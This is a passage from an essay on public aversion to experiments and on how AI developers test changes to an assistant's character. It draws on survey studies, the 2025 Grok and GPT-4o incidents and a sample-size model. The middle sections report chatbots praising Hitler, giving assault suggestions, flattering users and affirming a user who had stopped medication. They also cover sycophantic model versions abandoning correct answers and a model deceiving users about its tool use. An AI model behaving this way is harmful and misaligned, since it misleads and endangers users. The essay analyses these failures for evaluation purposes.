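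The raw figures for the same seven scenarios also fit the dessert explanation. Under that explanation, the share of people who object to a comparison can be at most the sum of the shares who object to each policy, which it would reach if nobody objected to both. For example, 19% of people objected to each of two ways of encouraging retirement saving, and 37% objected to comparing them. The share who objected to the comparison did not clearly exceed the sum in any of the seven scenarios.

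Meyer's team objected to calling this the correction of an error. It argued that the critics had combined new data with old data and reached a different conclusion. That description is reasonable, because the critics had paired answers from different people.

In the two remaining scenarios, the checklist and the drugs, the aversion persisted after the same reanalysis. Dietvorst and colleagues attributed this to the wording. A director who gives every doctor a badge seems to have thought only of badges, whereas one who runs the experiment obviously knows about posters too and keeps them from some patients for no stated reason, perhaps to save on printing. Similarly, Doctor Jones admits that he is unsure only when he experiments, and he may then be running an illegal trial. Readers might object to any of this without minding the comparison itself.

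The three critics had also reported six studies of their own on changes by companies in *Critical Condition*. People accepted an experiment when they accepted every policy in it. When they rejected one of the policies, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than the policy itself. Dietvorst and colleagues think this explains the anger at OkCupid's experiment, in which one policy was to lie to people about their matches.

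### Asking the same person about everything

Meyer's side responded with *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), which asked 1,955 people to rate policy A, policy B and the comparison in one of five scenarios, and then to rank the three. The table shows the average ratings. "Less-liked policy" is the average of the lower of the two ratings each person gave to A and B.

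| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | Less-liked policy | Comparison | Ranked comparison best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.85 | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% |
| Drugs in a walk-in clinic | 3.96 | 3.93 | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% |
| Genetic testing | 4.00 | 4.06 | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Retirement plans | 4.12 | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% |
| Driverless cars | 3.67 | 3.94 | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% |

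In four of the five scenarios, people rated the comparison below even the policy they liked less, which the dessert explanation can't account for. The critics had preferred two of these four scenarios, genetic testing and retirement plans, to the checklist and the drugs. The result is clearest for the walk-in clinic. People rated the two drugs almost identically, so there was hardly a less-liked drug to object to, but they still rated the comparison about 0.4 points lower. Across all five scenarios, 24% of participants called the comparison inappropriate but objected to neither policy.

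The new design also weakens the complaint about the checklist, because readers could see that a director who chose badges for everyone was deciding against the posters. It doesn't remove the worry that Doctor Jones might be breaking the law.

Participants were more divided than the averages suggest, with 44% ranking the comparison last and 37% ranking it first. For the walk-in clinic, most people ranked the comparison first even though its average rating was the lowest of the three, presumably because those who disliked it disliked it a lot. A developer that announced a comparison of two settings might therefore please many users and still get more angry messages than if it had picked one without saying anything.

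Heck and colleagues also defended the earlier surveys, in which each person saw only one option, arguing that people rarely learn which alternatives a decision-maker rejected. Users of AI assistants likewise notice the assistant's manner but seldom hear about the one the developer rejected.

### Driverless cars and unwelcome results

The driverless-car scenario was the exception, and the only one in which a machine makes decisions. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, used a German adaptation of it. In the scenario, the head of a driverless-car company wants drivers to be safe and to have as much freedom as possible, but some self-driving cars prevent people from taking control in an emergency. He could give every car a lever that switches between self-driving and human driving. He could instead program every car so that any touch of the brakes,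 gas pedal or steering wheel overrides the self-driving mode. Or he could build half the cars each way and, after a year, adopt the design that proves safer.

Heck and colleagues couldn't explain why people objected less to this comparison. Disagreement over which policy was worse doesn't fully account for it, because people disagreed about as much in the genetic-testing scenario, which produced the most aversion. Maybe people expect carmakers to test their designs, and crashes seem a sensible thing to count. One scenario can't show that the public is relaxed about experiments with AI. How a driver takes back control is also mostly a matter of usability and safety, unlike whose side an assistant takes in a quarrel.

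The genetic-testing scenario is a better guide to value settings, even though it involves no AI. In the German version, an ancestry-testing company decides which health risks it will offer to report to customers. It can offer to report only the risks they can act on, or to report every raised risk and say which conditions are treatable. An AI assistant faces a similar choice whenever the truth is unwelcome.

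In the survey by Heck and colleagues, 46% of participants rated this comparison below both policies, the highest share in the five scenarios. When Chlond and colleagues asked people which of the three options was morally most appropriate, only 8% chose the comparison, while 69% chose the offer to report everything. Most respondents apparently thought they already knew the right answer. They may also have noticed that the company planned to adopt whichever policy satisfied customers most, which is a strange way to decide what people should be able to learn about their own health.

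### Other countries, other wordings and a pandemic

ODISSEI's *policy experimentation aversion*, a description of a Dutch research project, points out that neither of the first two teams had surveyed a representative sample of any population. Mažar (2023), working with Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis of Aarhus University in Denmark, challenged the finding most directly in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*. They ran seven studies with 5,200 participants. An exact repeat of an earlier study found the same effect. The other six studies varied the wording, the country and the website that supplied the participants, and didn't provide enough evidence of a general aversion. Elbæk said in Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* that the original studies were far too narrow for a general claim.

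Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the six studies had changed too many things at once. Participants judged several hospitals instead of one doctor, read about past decisions instead of present ones, and answered six questions about each hospital instead of one. Some of those questions revealed aversion and others didn't. Bas and colleagues suspected that the long descriptions may have bored participants and made them answer carelessly.

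Nobody can tell which change made the aversion disappear. But if new wording and a few extra questions can remove it, the aversion probably isn't a fixed feature of how people think about experiments.

Meyer's team, meanwhile, had surveyed 2,909 laypeople and 2,149 clinicians between August 2020 and February 2021, when medical trials were front-page news (Vogt, Heck and colleagues, *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*). The news coverage doesn't seem to have made people less averse to experiments. Among laypeople, 41% rated the checklist experiment below both policies, against 37% before the pandemic. People were also averse to comparing two mask rules, and two ways of positioning patients on ventilators. Across scenarios, between 28% and 57% of participants showed aversion, and no more than 35% rated the experiment above both policies.

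These surveys never said whether the people in the experiment would give consent. In separate work, the team found that telling respondents that participants would consent reduced objections but did not eliminate them. Vogt and colleagues also mention research that asked people how likely they would be to choose treatment at a hospital running a trial and found neither aversion nor enthusiasm. If the effect of consent carries over to AI assistants, a developer who asks users first will face less resistance, which is a practical reason to ask in addition to any ethical one.

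### "The experts must already know"

Some participants thought there was nothing to learn from a comparison. In the four studies where Meyer and colleagues classified the comments, 9.5% of people wrote that the doctor, the director or some other expert already knew, or ought to know, which option was better. The team calls this a proxy illusion of knowledge because people credit the knowledge to someone else.

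This belief can widen the gap by making an untested policy look better, since a doctor who prescribes drug A to everyone presumably has a reason, and by making the comparison look worse, since a doctor who compares A with B is admitting ignorance. Of those who expressed the belief, 56% used it to defend the untested policy and 18% to criticize the experiment. The belief came up even in the walk-in clinic, where different doctors prescribe different drugs to whoever walks in, which doesn't suggest that they know which drug is better.

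Covid offers a way to check this explanation, because early in the pandemic people had little reason to think that doctors already knew which drugs worked. Vogt and colleagues found that laypeople were not significantly averse to comparing Covid drugs or vaccines, and that 65% ranked the vaccine comparison as the best option, which fits the explanation. However, clinicians were averse to the drug comparison, even though they should have known best how little anyone knew. The team suggests that the urgency of the situation may have made clinicians prefer a clear decision. Chlond and colleagues' German survey also fits the explanation, because the more people thought was already known about a subject, the less they supported an experiment on it.

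AI developers may encourage the belief without meaning to. A company that changes how its AI behaves for everyone usually describes the change as an improvement, so users have little reason to suspect that it is a guess. On moral questions, people may also trust their own judgment instead of experts'. Someone who is sure that a good friend never takes sides in a quarrel won't see the point of an experiment on whether an AI should.

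### Disapproving and then choosing it anyway

The people who gave all these ratings had nothing to decide. Chlond and colleagues studied what people do when their answer matters, using a German program that gives low-income households vouchers to replace old refrigerators. Too few households use the vouchers. The program could send everyone a reworded letter that stresses the money they lose by keeping the old appliance, put a reminder tag inside every refrigerator, or randomly assign households to the letter or the tag.

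When the researchers asked which option was morally most appropriate, 39% of participants chose the experiment. They then gave 500 other people a vote that had some chance of deciding what would happen to 200 real households. Of these, 72% chose the experiment, even though they could also have kept the existing letter. In a small group of welfare officials and program managers, 67% also chose the experiment.

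Part of this gap comes from the question. Choosing the reworded letter as *most* appropriate doesn't mean objecting to the experiment, and 39% is not low when there are three options. When asked what the manager *should* do in a hypothetical case, 69% wanted the experiment. The voters also had a possible financial reason to want the results, because some of them would later earn money by predicting how many households replaced their refrigerators. But raising their chance of being invited to make these predictions from 10% to 90% made no clear difference to their votes.

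Refrigerator vouchers are an easy case because few people have moral feelings about a reminder tag. Across the six scenarios in the German survey, people supported experiments less when they found the subject more morally charged. Support for comparing two AI value settings would probably be lower than 72%, but these data aren't enough to estimate how much lower.

Politicians' fear of public objections may matter as much as the public's actual views. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that government agencies in Norway found it easier to roll out a program with uncertain effects on a large scale than to introduce it gradually so that researchers could study it. Politicians wanted to show that they could act, and they worried that people would not accept randomization. The refrigerator vote suggests that they may sometimes worry too much.

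### What a rating cannot settle

Even a perfect survey could not show whether it is right to run a comparison. While 18% of respondents complained about consent in an experiment, almost nobody did so about a universal policy. If that is inconsistent, people could either stop demanding consent for the comparison or start demanding it for the universal policy. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the second response would be consistent too. Demanding consent for a hospital poster would be absurd, but it is at least worth discussing for a new setting in an assistant that a billion people consult about their marriages.

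People's approval doesn't make an experiment acceptable either. In *Critical Condition*, participants accepted experiments that involved deception and unequal outcomes, as long as they accepted the policies being tested. An ethics board shouldn't approve a deceptive study just because most people in an online survey didn't mind it. People's objections still matter, even if they rest on a mistake, because a company that ignores them may lose its users' trust.

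The surveys give some support to Meyer's psychological claim. Some people object to comparing two policies when they object to neither, at least in some scenarios and with some wordings. But many others like the comparison best, and many of the objections to the comparison are objections to one of the policies. So we can't assume that a particular complaint about an AI company's experiment comes from the illusion.

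### Value settings as desserts

An assistant's value settings are likely to divide people much as the desserts do. In the case of the woman who asks about a quarrel with her partner, suppose 30% of the public think it is wrong for the assistant to question someone who may be describing abuse, and another 30% think it is wrong to take her side after hearing only her account. If the developer gives everyone the same setting, 30% object, whichever setting it is. If it compares the two, both groups object, so a developer that counted complaints would conclude that comparing is twice as bad.

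That conclusion would be a mistake. Serving all 100 diners dairy gives 30 people a dessert they can't eat, as does serving them all peanuts. The experiment gives dairy to about 15 of the people who can't digest it and peanuts to about 15 of those with the allergy, again about 30 in total. More people object to the experiment, even though it doesn't increase the number who get a dessert they can't eat. Letting the diners choose would reduce that number to zero.

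Telling the 60% that they are under an illusion would also be a mistake, because each of them may have a good objection to one of the settings. Meyer's argument doesn't address such objections, since premise 2 assumes that neither setting is unacceptable in itself. The developer has to find out why people object before it can rely on that premise.

Some objections are that one setting is bad for particular people whatever it does for others, much as a drug is bad for someone allergic to it. If the woman's partner is violent, an assistant that asks her to consider his point of view could put her in danger. Experts might disagree about which setting is better on average and still agree that she shouldn't get that one. Doctors keep patients out of a drug trial if one of the drugs would be unsafe for them. Similarly, a developer could have the assistant drop both settings and follow established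 safety advice as soon as a user mentions violence. The developer would need the same exception if it gave everyone the questioning setting.

Other people object to a setting on principle, whoever receives it. Someone who thinks an assistant should never take sides based on one person's account has a reason to prefer the comparison to giving everyone the side-taking setting, because half as many people would get that setting. But she has a stronger reason to want everyone to get the other setting, and if her objection is moral, results about couples need not change her mind.

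Dietvorst and colleagues advise organizations to keep objectionable policies out of their experiments. A restaurant can do this by serving an inoffensive food such as fruit, but an AI developer may have no setting that offends nobody. The developer can still learn a lot by asking the same people about both settings and the comparison, as Heck and colleagues did. If people mostly object to one of the settings, the developer should reconsider giving it to anyone. If they accept both settings and dislike only the comparison, the developer will probably do more good by asking for their consent and admitting that nobody yet knows which setting is better.

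## Grok and GPT-4o in 2025: one faulty change released untested, one released after a test

The people in these surveys judged imaginary decisions, but in 2025 two AI companies made real ones that went badly wrong. In April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's personality after an A/B test in which users preferred the new version. In July, Elon Musk's xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok, apparently without testing the change. On a simple reading of Meyer's argument, OpenAI acted more responsibly. It probably did, but its test didn't prevent the failure and may have helped cause it.

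### Sixteen hours of Grok

Grok replies in public to people who tag it in posts on X, Musk's social network. On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly and that users would notice the difference. Around that weekend, according to PolitiFact, xAI edited Grok's system prompt, the model's standing instructions. xAI added instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok had to be able to substantiate such claims, Fortune (2025) noted.

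xAI made these edits on purpose. It says that a second change, late on July 7, was an accident. In a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quoted at length, the company explained that an update to the code around the bot had brought back a set of discarded instructions. It blamed three of them. Grok was to tell it like it is without fear of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, following these instructions meant joining in.

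Grok did so for hours on July 8. It praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and treated a user's Jewish-sounding surname as a sign of extremism, Jewish Insider reported. It also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into another user's house and sexually assaulting him. xAI said its staff noticed the problem that morning. They switched off the replies about 16 hours after the update, which means mid-afternoon in California. The company then deleted the instructions, rebuilt the system and published the new prompt.

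In August xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress in a letter that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple" and that the underlying model had not changed. She said that xAI evaluates Grok extensively before any update. But neither her letter, as Jewish Insider reported it, nor the July statement, as Engadget quoted it, describes a test of this update, and xAI could hardly have tested a change it didn't know it was making.

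In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), U.S. senators asked which safety tests xAI completes before it updates Grok, and whether any of them measure the risk of antisemitism. In May, Grok had expressed doubt that the Nazis killed six million Jews and had ranted about a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to The Intercept (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorized modification and promised a round-the-clock monitoring team.

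### A check without users would probably have been enough

xAI's explanation of the July posts is plausible but not certain. Two changes had reached Grok within a few days, and timing alone can't show which one was responsible. The company did look beyond timing. It ran *ablations*, in which engineers take out parts of a system, here lines of the instructions, and see whether the bad behavior stops. That is good evidence, although it comes from xAI alone. The company also seems to have had doubts about its deliberate edit, because it took the permission to be politically incorrect out of the prompt for Grok 3, the version that had produced the posts. The Decoder found a similar permission in the prompt for Grok 4, which, as CBS News reported, xAI launched a day after the scandal.

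An ablation compares a model's replies, not what happens to people. xAI's engineers could have done something similar before the update went live by showing the bot a few dozen offensive threads and reading its answers. Finding the problem probably wouldn't have taken much ingenuity, since some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting. There was also a precedent. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recalled that in 2016, users of Twitter (now X) baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler less than 24 hours after its release.

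A randomized comparison would have been the wrong tool for Grok. Premise 2 fails because nobody needs data on users to know that a chatbot should not praise Hitler. Giving the revived instructions to only half of X's users might have halved the number of hateful replies, but Grok posts in public, so the other half would have read them too. xAI's fault was not testing the instructions, and random assignment would have added nothing to even a crude test.

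The deliberate edit changed a value setting of the kind Meyer's argument might cover, because informed people disagree about how far a chatbot should distrust the news media. A comparison could have measured, for instance, whether users of the new version came to believe more or fewer false stories, but xAI gave the new line to everybody. Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, told Fortune that editing a system prompt can alter a model's behavior quickly, without a full update. That makes a bad edit easy to undo, but it also makes skipping the test tempting.

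### The GPT-4o update

Musk said the problem was that Grok had been too eager to please. Ten weeks earlier, OpenAI had a different form of the same fault with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

In one stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's answers using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing changes separately can miss this kind of problem, since a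 little more warmth and a little more attention to feedback may be cloying only when combined.

The new model then went through OpenAI's usual review. It did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as math, coding and chat performance. The safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had written in its Model Spec that the model should avoid it.

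*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI then gave a handful of candidate versions to some of its users. A version that employees came to call HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how clearly the team said so. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI then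 gave good numbers more weight than its experts' unease.

OpenAI released the update to all users on April 24 and 25. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected some of the responses people then reported. In these reports, ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. It also told a user it was proud of them after they said they had stopped medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

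### What the A/B test counted

OpenAI lists the kinds of data that its small A/B tests collect, and all of them are versions of user approval:

- *Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.* Someone who has just read that her business idea is brilliant has little reason to press thumbs-down.
- *Preferences between two answers shown side by side.* If one answer tells a woman she was right to be angry with her partner, and the other asks what he would say about it, she may well prefer the first, whether or not it is fair to him.
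- *Usage patterns, including how often people return.* People tend to come back to company they enjoy.

None of these measures shows whether the praise was deserved, whether the user went on to make a better decision, or how anyone else fared, so a flattering model looks like a good one. The measures can catch flattery that annoys people, and HH did annoy many people later. But because they are averages, they can still go up when most users like an answer slightly more and a minority can't stand it.

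An average also hides rare and serious harm. Later in 2025, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. A model could make things much worse for all of them while barely changing the average satisfaction score. Some of them might even have raised the score, since people with delusions may be very satisfied with an assistant that affirms them.

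The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had another problem. OpenAI had used such ratings to train the model and then used them again to judge it, so good ratings showed little about whether the model was actually better. Testing HH on more users wouldn't have helped, because a larger sample would only have measured the same ratings more precisely.

As far as anyone can tell, the randomized test correctly showed that users liked HH more and that HH made them return more often. OpenAI also needed to know whether HH was sycophantic, which it could have tested without involving any users. For example, it could have described the same quarrel to the model twice, once from each partner's side, and checked whether the model told both partners they were right. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and some experts were astounded that OpenAI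 didn't have one.

### Approval and accuracy

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) shows how far approval can diverge from other things that matter, such as accuracy. The study used four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The "soft" sycophant was told to be supportive and disagree only very gently, and the "hard" sycophant was told to put agreement ahead of accuracy. The baseline got no such instructions.

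The researchers first tested the four versions without human participants. The table shows three of the results. In the first test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers and argued for a wrong or alternative answer. The second used ordinary questions with no pressure. The third used 1,591 personal conflicts, each told once from each side, and measured how often the model cleared both narrators of blame.

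| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Correct without pressure | Cleared both sides of the same conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 53% | 19% |
| Baseline | 60% | 54% | 25% |
| Soft sycophant | 45% | 54% | 41% |
| Hard sycophant | 9% | 54% | 63% |

The instructions barely affected the model's factual knowledge, but they strongly affected whether it kept its correct answers when challenged and whether it told each person in the same quarrel that they were right.

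Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 volunteers to one of the four versions. Each volunteer discussed with the assistant whether social media companies should moderate more, whether a four-day week should be standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then rated it on five-point scales. The objective version scored 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the hard sycophant. For satisfaction it scored 3.76, against 4.41 for the baseline, and for trust 3.73, against the baseline's 4.26. The baseline and the two sycophants did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

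A developer that ran this comparison and counted only approval would therefore drop the version that kept to the truth best. It would also see no clear difference between an ordinary assistant and one that gives up nearly every correct answer when someone pushes back. With only about 50 volunteers per version, the study could have missed small differences in approval that a company with millions of users would find. But there is no reason to think those differences would favor the more truthful assistant.

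The volunteers discussed matters of opinion, and the researchers measured accuracy separately on other questions, so the study doesn't show that people like false answers. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. If so, a developer could close much of the gap by training the model to disagree more politely.

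It is also unclear whether the agreeable versions harmed anyone. Volunteers changed their stated opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. They became less confident of their opinion in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% of those with the baseline, but the evidence for an effect on confidence was weaker once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they had run. In a second experiment, 198 people got feedback from one of the four versions on two emails they had written. Their drafts improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and the final quality was similar across versions.

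Whether that loss of confidence is good or bad is a moral question, which we can't answer from the numbers alone. Someone who has never considered the other side of an argument should perhaps be less sure of herself, but not someone who is right that her partner is cruel. The exchanges were also short and dealt with plastics and noisy neighbors. Effects that build up over time would appear only in trials that follow people for weeks.

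Approval still matters, because if Ruth, the exhausted carer, feels that the assistant looks down on her, she may close the window before it asks the question that would have helped. Developers have good reason to measure whether users feel respected, as long as they also measure something that flattery can't improve.

### How developers test changes in character now

OpenAI drew much the same conclusion in May 2025 and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and said it would announce even subtle changes. Three months after the update, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

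OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more systematic method. The company takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details and the old model's last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. Automatic graders then count how often the new answers go wrong. Users don't see these answers, so the method puts nobody at risk from the new model.

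In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested how well this works. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, either forbidden content or misaligned actions such as deceiving the user about tools. When the true rate changed by at least half between one model and the next, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older method, which uses deliberately difficult prompts, was right in 7. Typical estimates were off by a factor of about 1.5. The worst estimate for GPT-5.4, of how often it used a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was off by a factor of 21.

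Such a simulation would probably have caught HH, but only if OpenAI had also told a grader to look for flattery. In April 2025 the company had plenty of conversations to replay but no measure of sycophancy, and no method of collecting data makes up for lacking one.

The method has two limits that matter for value settings. It can't be expected to find behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which at ChatGPT's size could still affect thousands of people a week. It also covers only the model's next answer. It can show that a new version questions the woman's account of her quarrel more often than the old one did, but finding out whether she then talks to her partner, leaves him or asks a different chatbot requires observing people.

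Developers also release models in stages, though they usually don't choose the early users at random. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The more powerful GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's own staff could use it, and only some of them could at first, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In September, OpenAI released the model to a limited group of organizations and, within days, to paying ChatGPT users, The Next Web (2026) reported.

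These precautions were mainly a response to Astra's hacking abilities, but the same document also covers some aspects of the model's character. OpenAI tested whether the model encourages users under 18 to rely on it emotionally, using some of the hardest examples it could find in real use. A model that scores well avoids a known failing with teenagers, but it may still give adults bad advice about their marriages.

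A change to a model's manner can still reach everybody at about the same time. In May 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model for all users. In its announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the company promised a more natural conversational tone and described the model as the "daily driver" of hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI had tested the model beforehand, and its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation in which simulated users hold difficult conversations about mental health. One part of the release, which lets the model draw more on a user's past chats, came in stages. According to The AI Track's *OpenAI Makes GPT-5.5 Instant the Default ChatGPT Model*, Plus and Pro subscribers got it first, and OpenAI began extending it to free users in June. Because OpenAI didn't choose the first group at random, we could learn little about the effect of the change by comparing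 the two groups.

xAI publishes less. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that leading developers usually provide, and said it had run internal evaluations but gave no details, as another article in Fortune (2025) reported. A year later it tried out Grok 4.5 privately at two of Musk's companies, SpaceX and Tesla. Musk then widened access because the feedback was positive, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*. For a model meant for coding and office work, that is a reasonable start. As a test of character it would repeat OpenAI's mistake, with the added difficulty that the testers worked for the man whose product they were rating.

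Anthropic's tests of Claude's relationship advice came closer to measuring the right thing, because a good grade didn't depend on pleasing the user. But like OpenAI's simulations, they examined only the model's answers.

Commercial pressure also pushes developers to seek users' approval again. In October 2025, after some users complained that the safer GPT-5 was cold, the head of ChatGPT told employees that it wasn't connecting with people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a set of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. HH had also done well on that kind of measure.

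### False confidence and quick correction

OpenAI's comparison produced reliable knowledge about what users liked, and that knowledge guided the choice of HH. But the comparison fell short of premise 4 because it measured how much users liked each version, which is rarely the only thing that makes one value setting better than another.

The test may even have made the decision worse. OpenAI says it launched the update because of positive signals from users who had tried it. Without those signals, it would have weighed its experts' doubts against some good scores in math, coding and chat, and it might have waited, though nobody can know. People easily give a number from thousands of users more weight than a colleague's sense that something is off, even when only the colleague is judging what matters.

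This doesn't show that OpenAI wronged the people in the test. They got a flattering assistant a little earlier than everyone else, and they would have got it anyway if OpenAI had released HH without a test. So Meyer's claim that comparing is no worse still holds for them, but the claim that it is better doesn't, at least in this case.

OpenAI learned more from two days of universal deployment than it had from the test. Users quickly posted examples of absurd praise, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within four days of starting its release. One could argue that a developer should simply release a change, watch closely and be ready to undo it.

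This argument has some merit. A person whose assistant calls her a genius may believe it, but the compliment is less convincing once thousands of others report receiving it too. People in a small, unannounced test have little chance to compare their responses. Users can also complain about faults that the developer never thought to measure.

But OpenAI could have learned most of this while exposing far fewer people to the update. It could have told a few thousand people that they were trying a new personality, let them talk to one another and read what they wrote. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The complaints also didn't explain the fault, so OpenAI's teams still had to examine the parts of the update to find the cause.

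The update also couldn't be fully reversed. OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, but it couldn't take back the advice HH had given to anyone it encouraged to quit a job or stop taking medication. Georgetown Law asked how, if at all, OpenAI had told such people what had happened. A developer that waits too long to undo a mistake may also find that users have come to depend on it. When OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o in February 2026, some users objected that its personality was emotionally important to them.

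Quick correction depends above all on somebody noticing the problem. HH was so bad that people laughed at it. OpenAI then restored a version from March, known internally as GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that GG was too sycophantic as well when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had gone too far. OpenAI kept it because it was better at math, science and coding than its predecessors. A less validating model did not replace GPT-4o as the default until August.

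Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to the hospital and three died. Millions of people had used GG for months, but without a comparison group nobody can say how many of these crises the sycophantic versions caused.

Many faults in a value setting would be even harder to notice. If an assistant slightly favored the user in every quarrel, each answer would seem sensible to the person reading it, and nobody would share a screenshot of it. The other person in the quarrel would never see the conversation. Such an assistant could stay in use for years, with excellent ratings, unless its developer tested for the fault with a measure that doesn't depend on users noticing it.

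## A worked example: two advice settings and a billion users

OpenAI drew the wrong conclusion from its test of GPT-4o because the test measured the wrong thing. To judge comparisons in general, we also need to know how much a good one helps, and how poor a measure has to be before tossing a coin would be better. We can roughly estimate both with a simple model.

Suppose a developer with a billion users is choosing between two ways of advising people about quarrels. Setting A supports the user's account, and setting B questions it. A month later, each user gets a score from 0 to 100 for how well things have turned out for everyone involved. Assume for now that this score captures everything that matters morally and that the developer can measure it. These assumptions are unrealistic, but they show how a comparison would work under ideal conditions.

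Scores differ a lot between users because their quarrels differ. We assume that the standard deviation of users' scores, *s*, is 20 points. The choice of setting matters much less, so we assume that the standard deviation of the settings' average effects, *σ*, is 1 point. About two thirds of the settings a developer might try would then have an average score within a point of the typical one. To represent equipoise, we also assume that the effects of A and B are independent, follow a bell curve, and are equally promising in advance.

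### What there is to gain

The better of two such settings beats the worse by 2σ/√π on average, or about 1.13 points. A developer that picks one on a hunch gets the better one half the time, so it loses half of that gap on average. That loss is σ/√π, or about 0.56 points per user, and is the most a developer could expect to gain by testing.

A real test gains less, because chance affects which users end up in each arm. If *n* people try each setting, the random error in each arm's average has a variance of s²/n, while the real differences between settings have a variance of σ². Let r = s²/σ², which is 400 here. This is the number of people per arm at which the noise is as large as the real differences. The real part makes up n/(n + r) of the variation that the developer sees, and the gain for each later user is

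(σ/√π) × √(n/(n + r))

The square root appears because the gain depends on the correlation between observed and true results, which is the square root of the share of observed variance that comes from true differences. With 400 people per arm, that share is half, so the developer gets 71% of the possible gain.

### How many people to test

The people in the test do no better on average than if the developer had picked without testing, since half of them get each setting. Only the remaining N − 2n users get the winner, where *N* is the total number of users. The total gain is therefore

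(N − 2n) × (σ/√π) × √(n/(n + r))

A larger test picks the better setting more often but leaves fewer people to benefit. To find the best size, we set the derivative with respect to n to zero, which gives 4n² + 6rn − rN = 0. The positive solution is

n = √(rN/4 + (3r/4)²) − 3r/4

*Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) derives the same formula for companies that try two web pages or advertisements on some customers and give the winner to the rest. For a website expecting 100,000 visitors, with σ estimated from 2,101 earlier website tests, the formula gives a test size of 2,284 visitors per version. Medical statisticians have discussed the same trade-off for decades. They call the future patients who stand to benefit the "patient horizon", according to *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*.

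When N is very large, the best n is close to (s/σ) × √N/2. A developer with four times as many users therefore needs a test only twice as large.

For a billion users, the formula gives about 316,000 people per arm, so the two arms together include about 0.06% of users. The table compares this with other sizes.

| People per arm | Chance of picking the worse setting | Average share of users who get it | Average gain per user |
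|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untested pick) | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 18% | 18% | 0.48 points |
| 10,000 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 0.55 points |
| 316,000 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.56 points |
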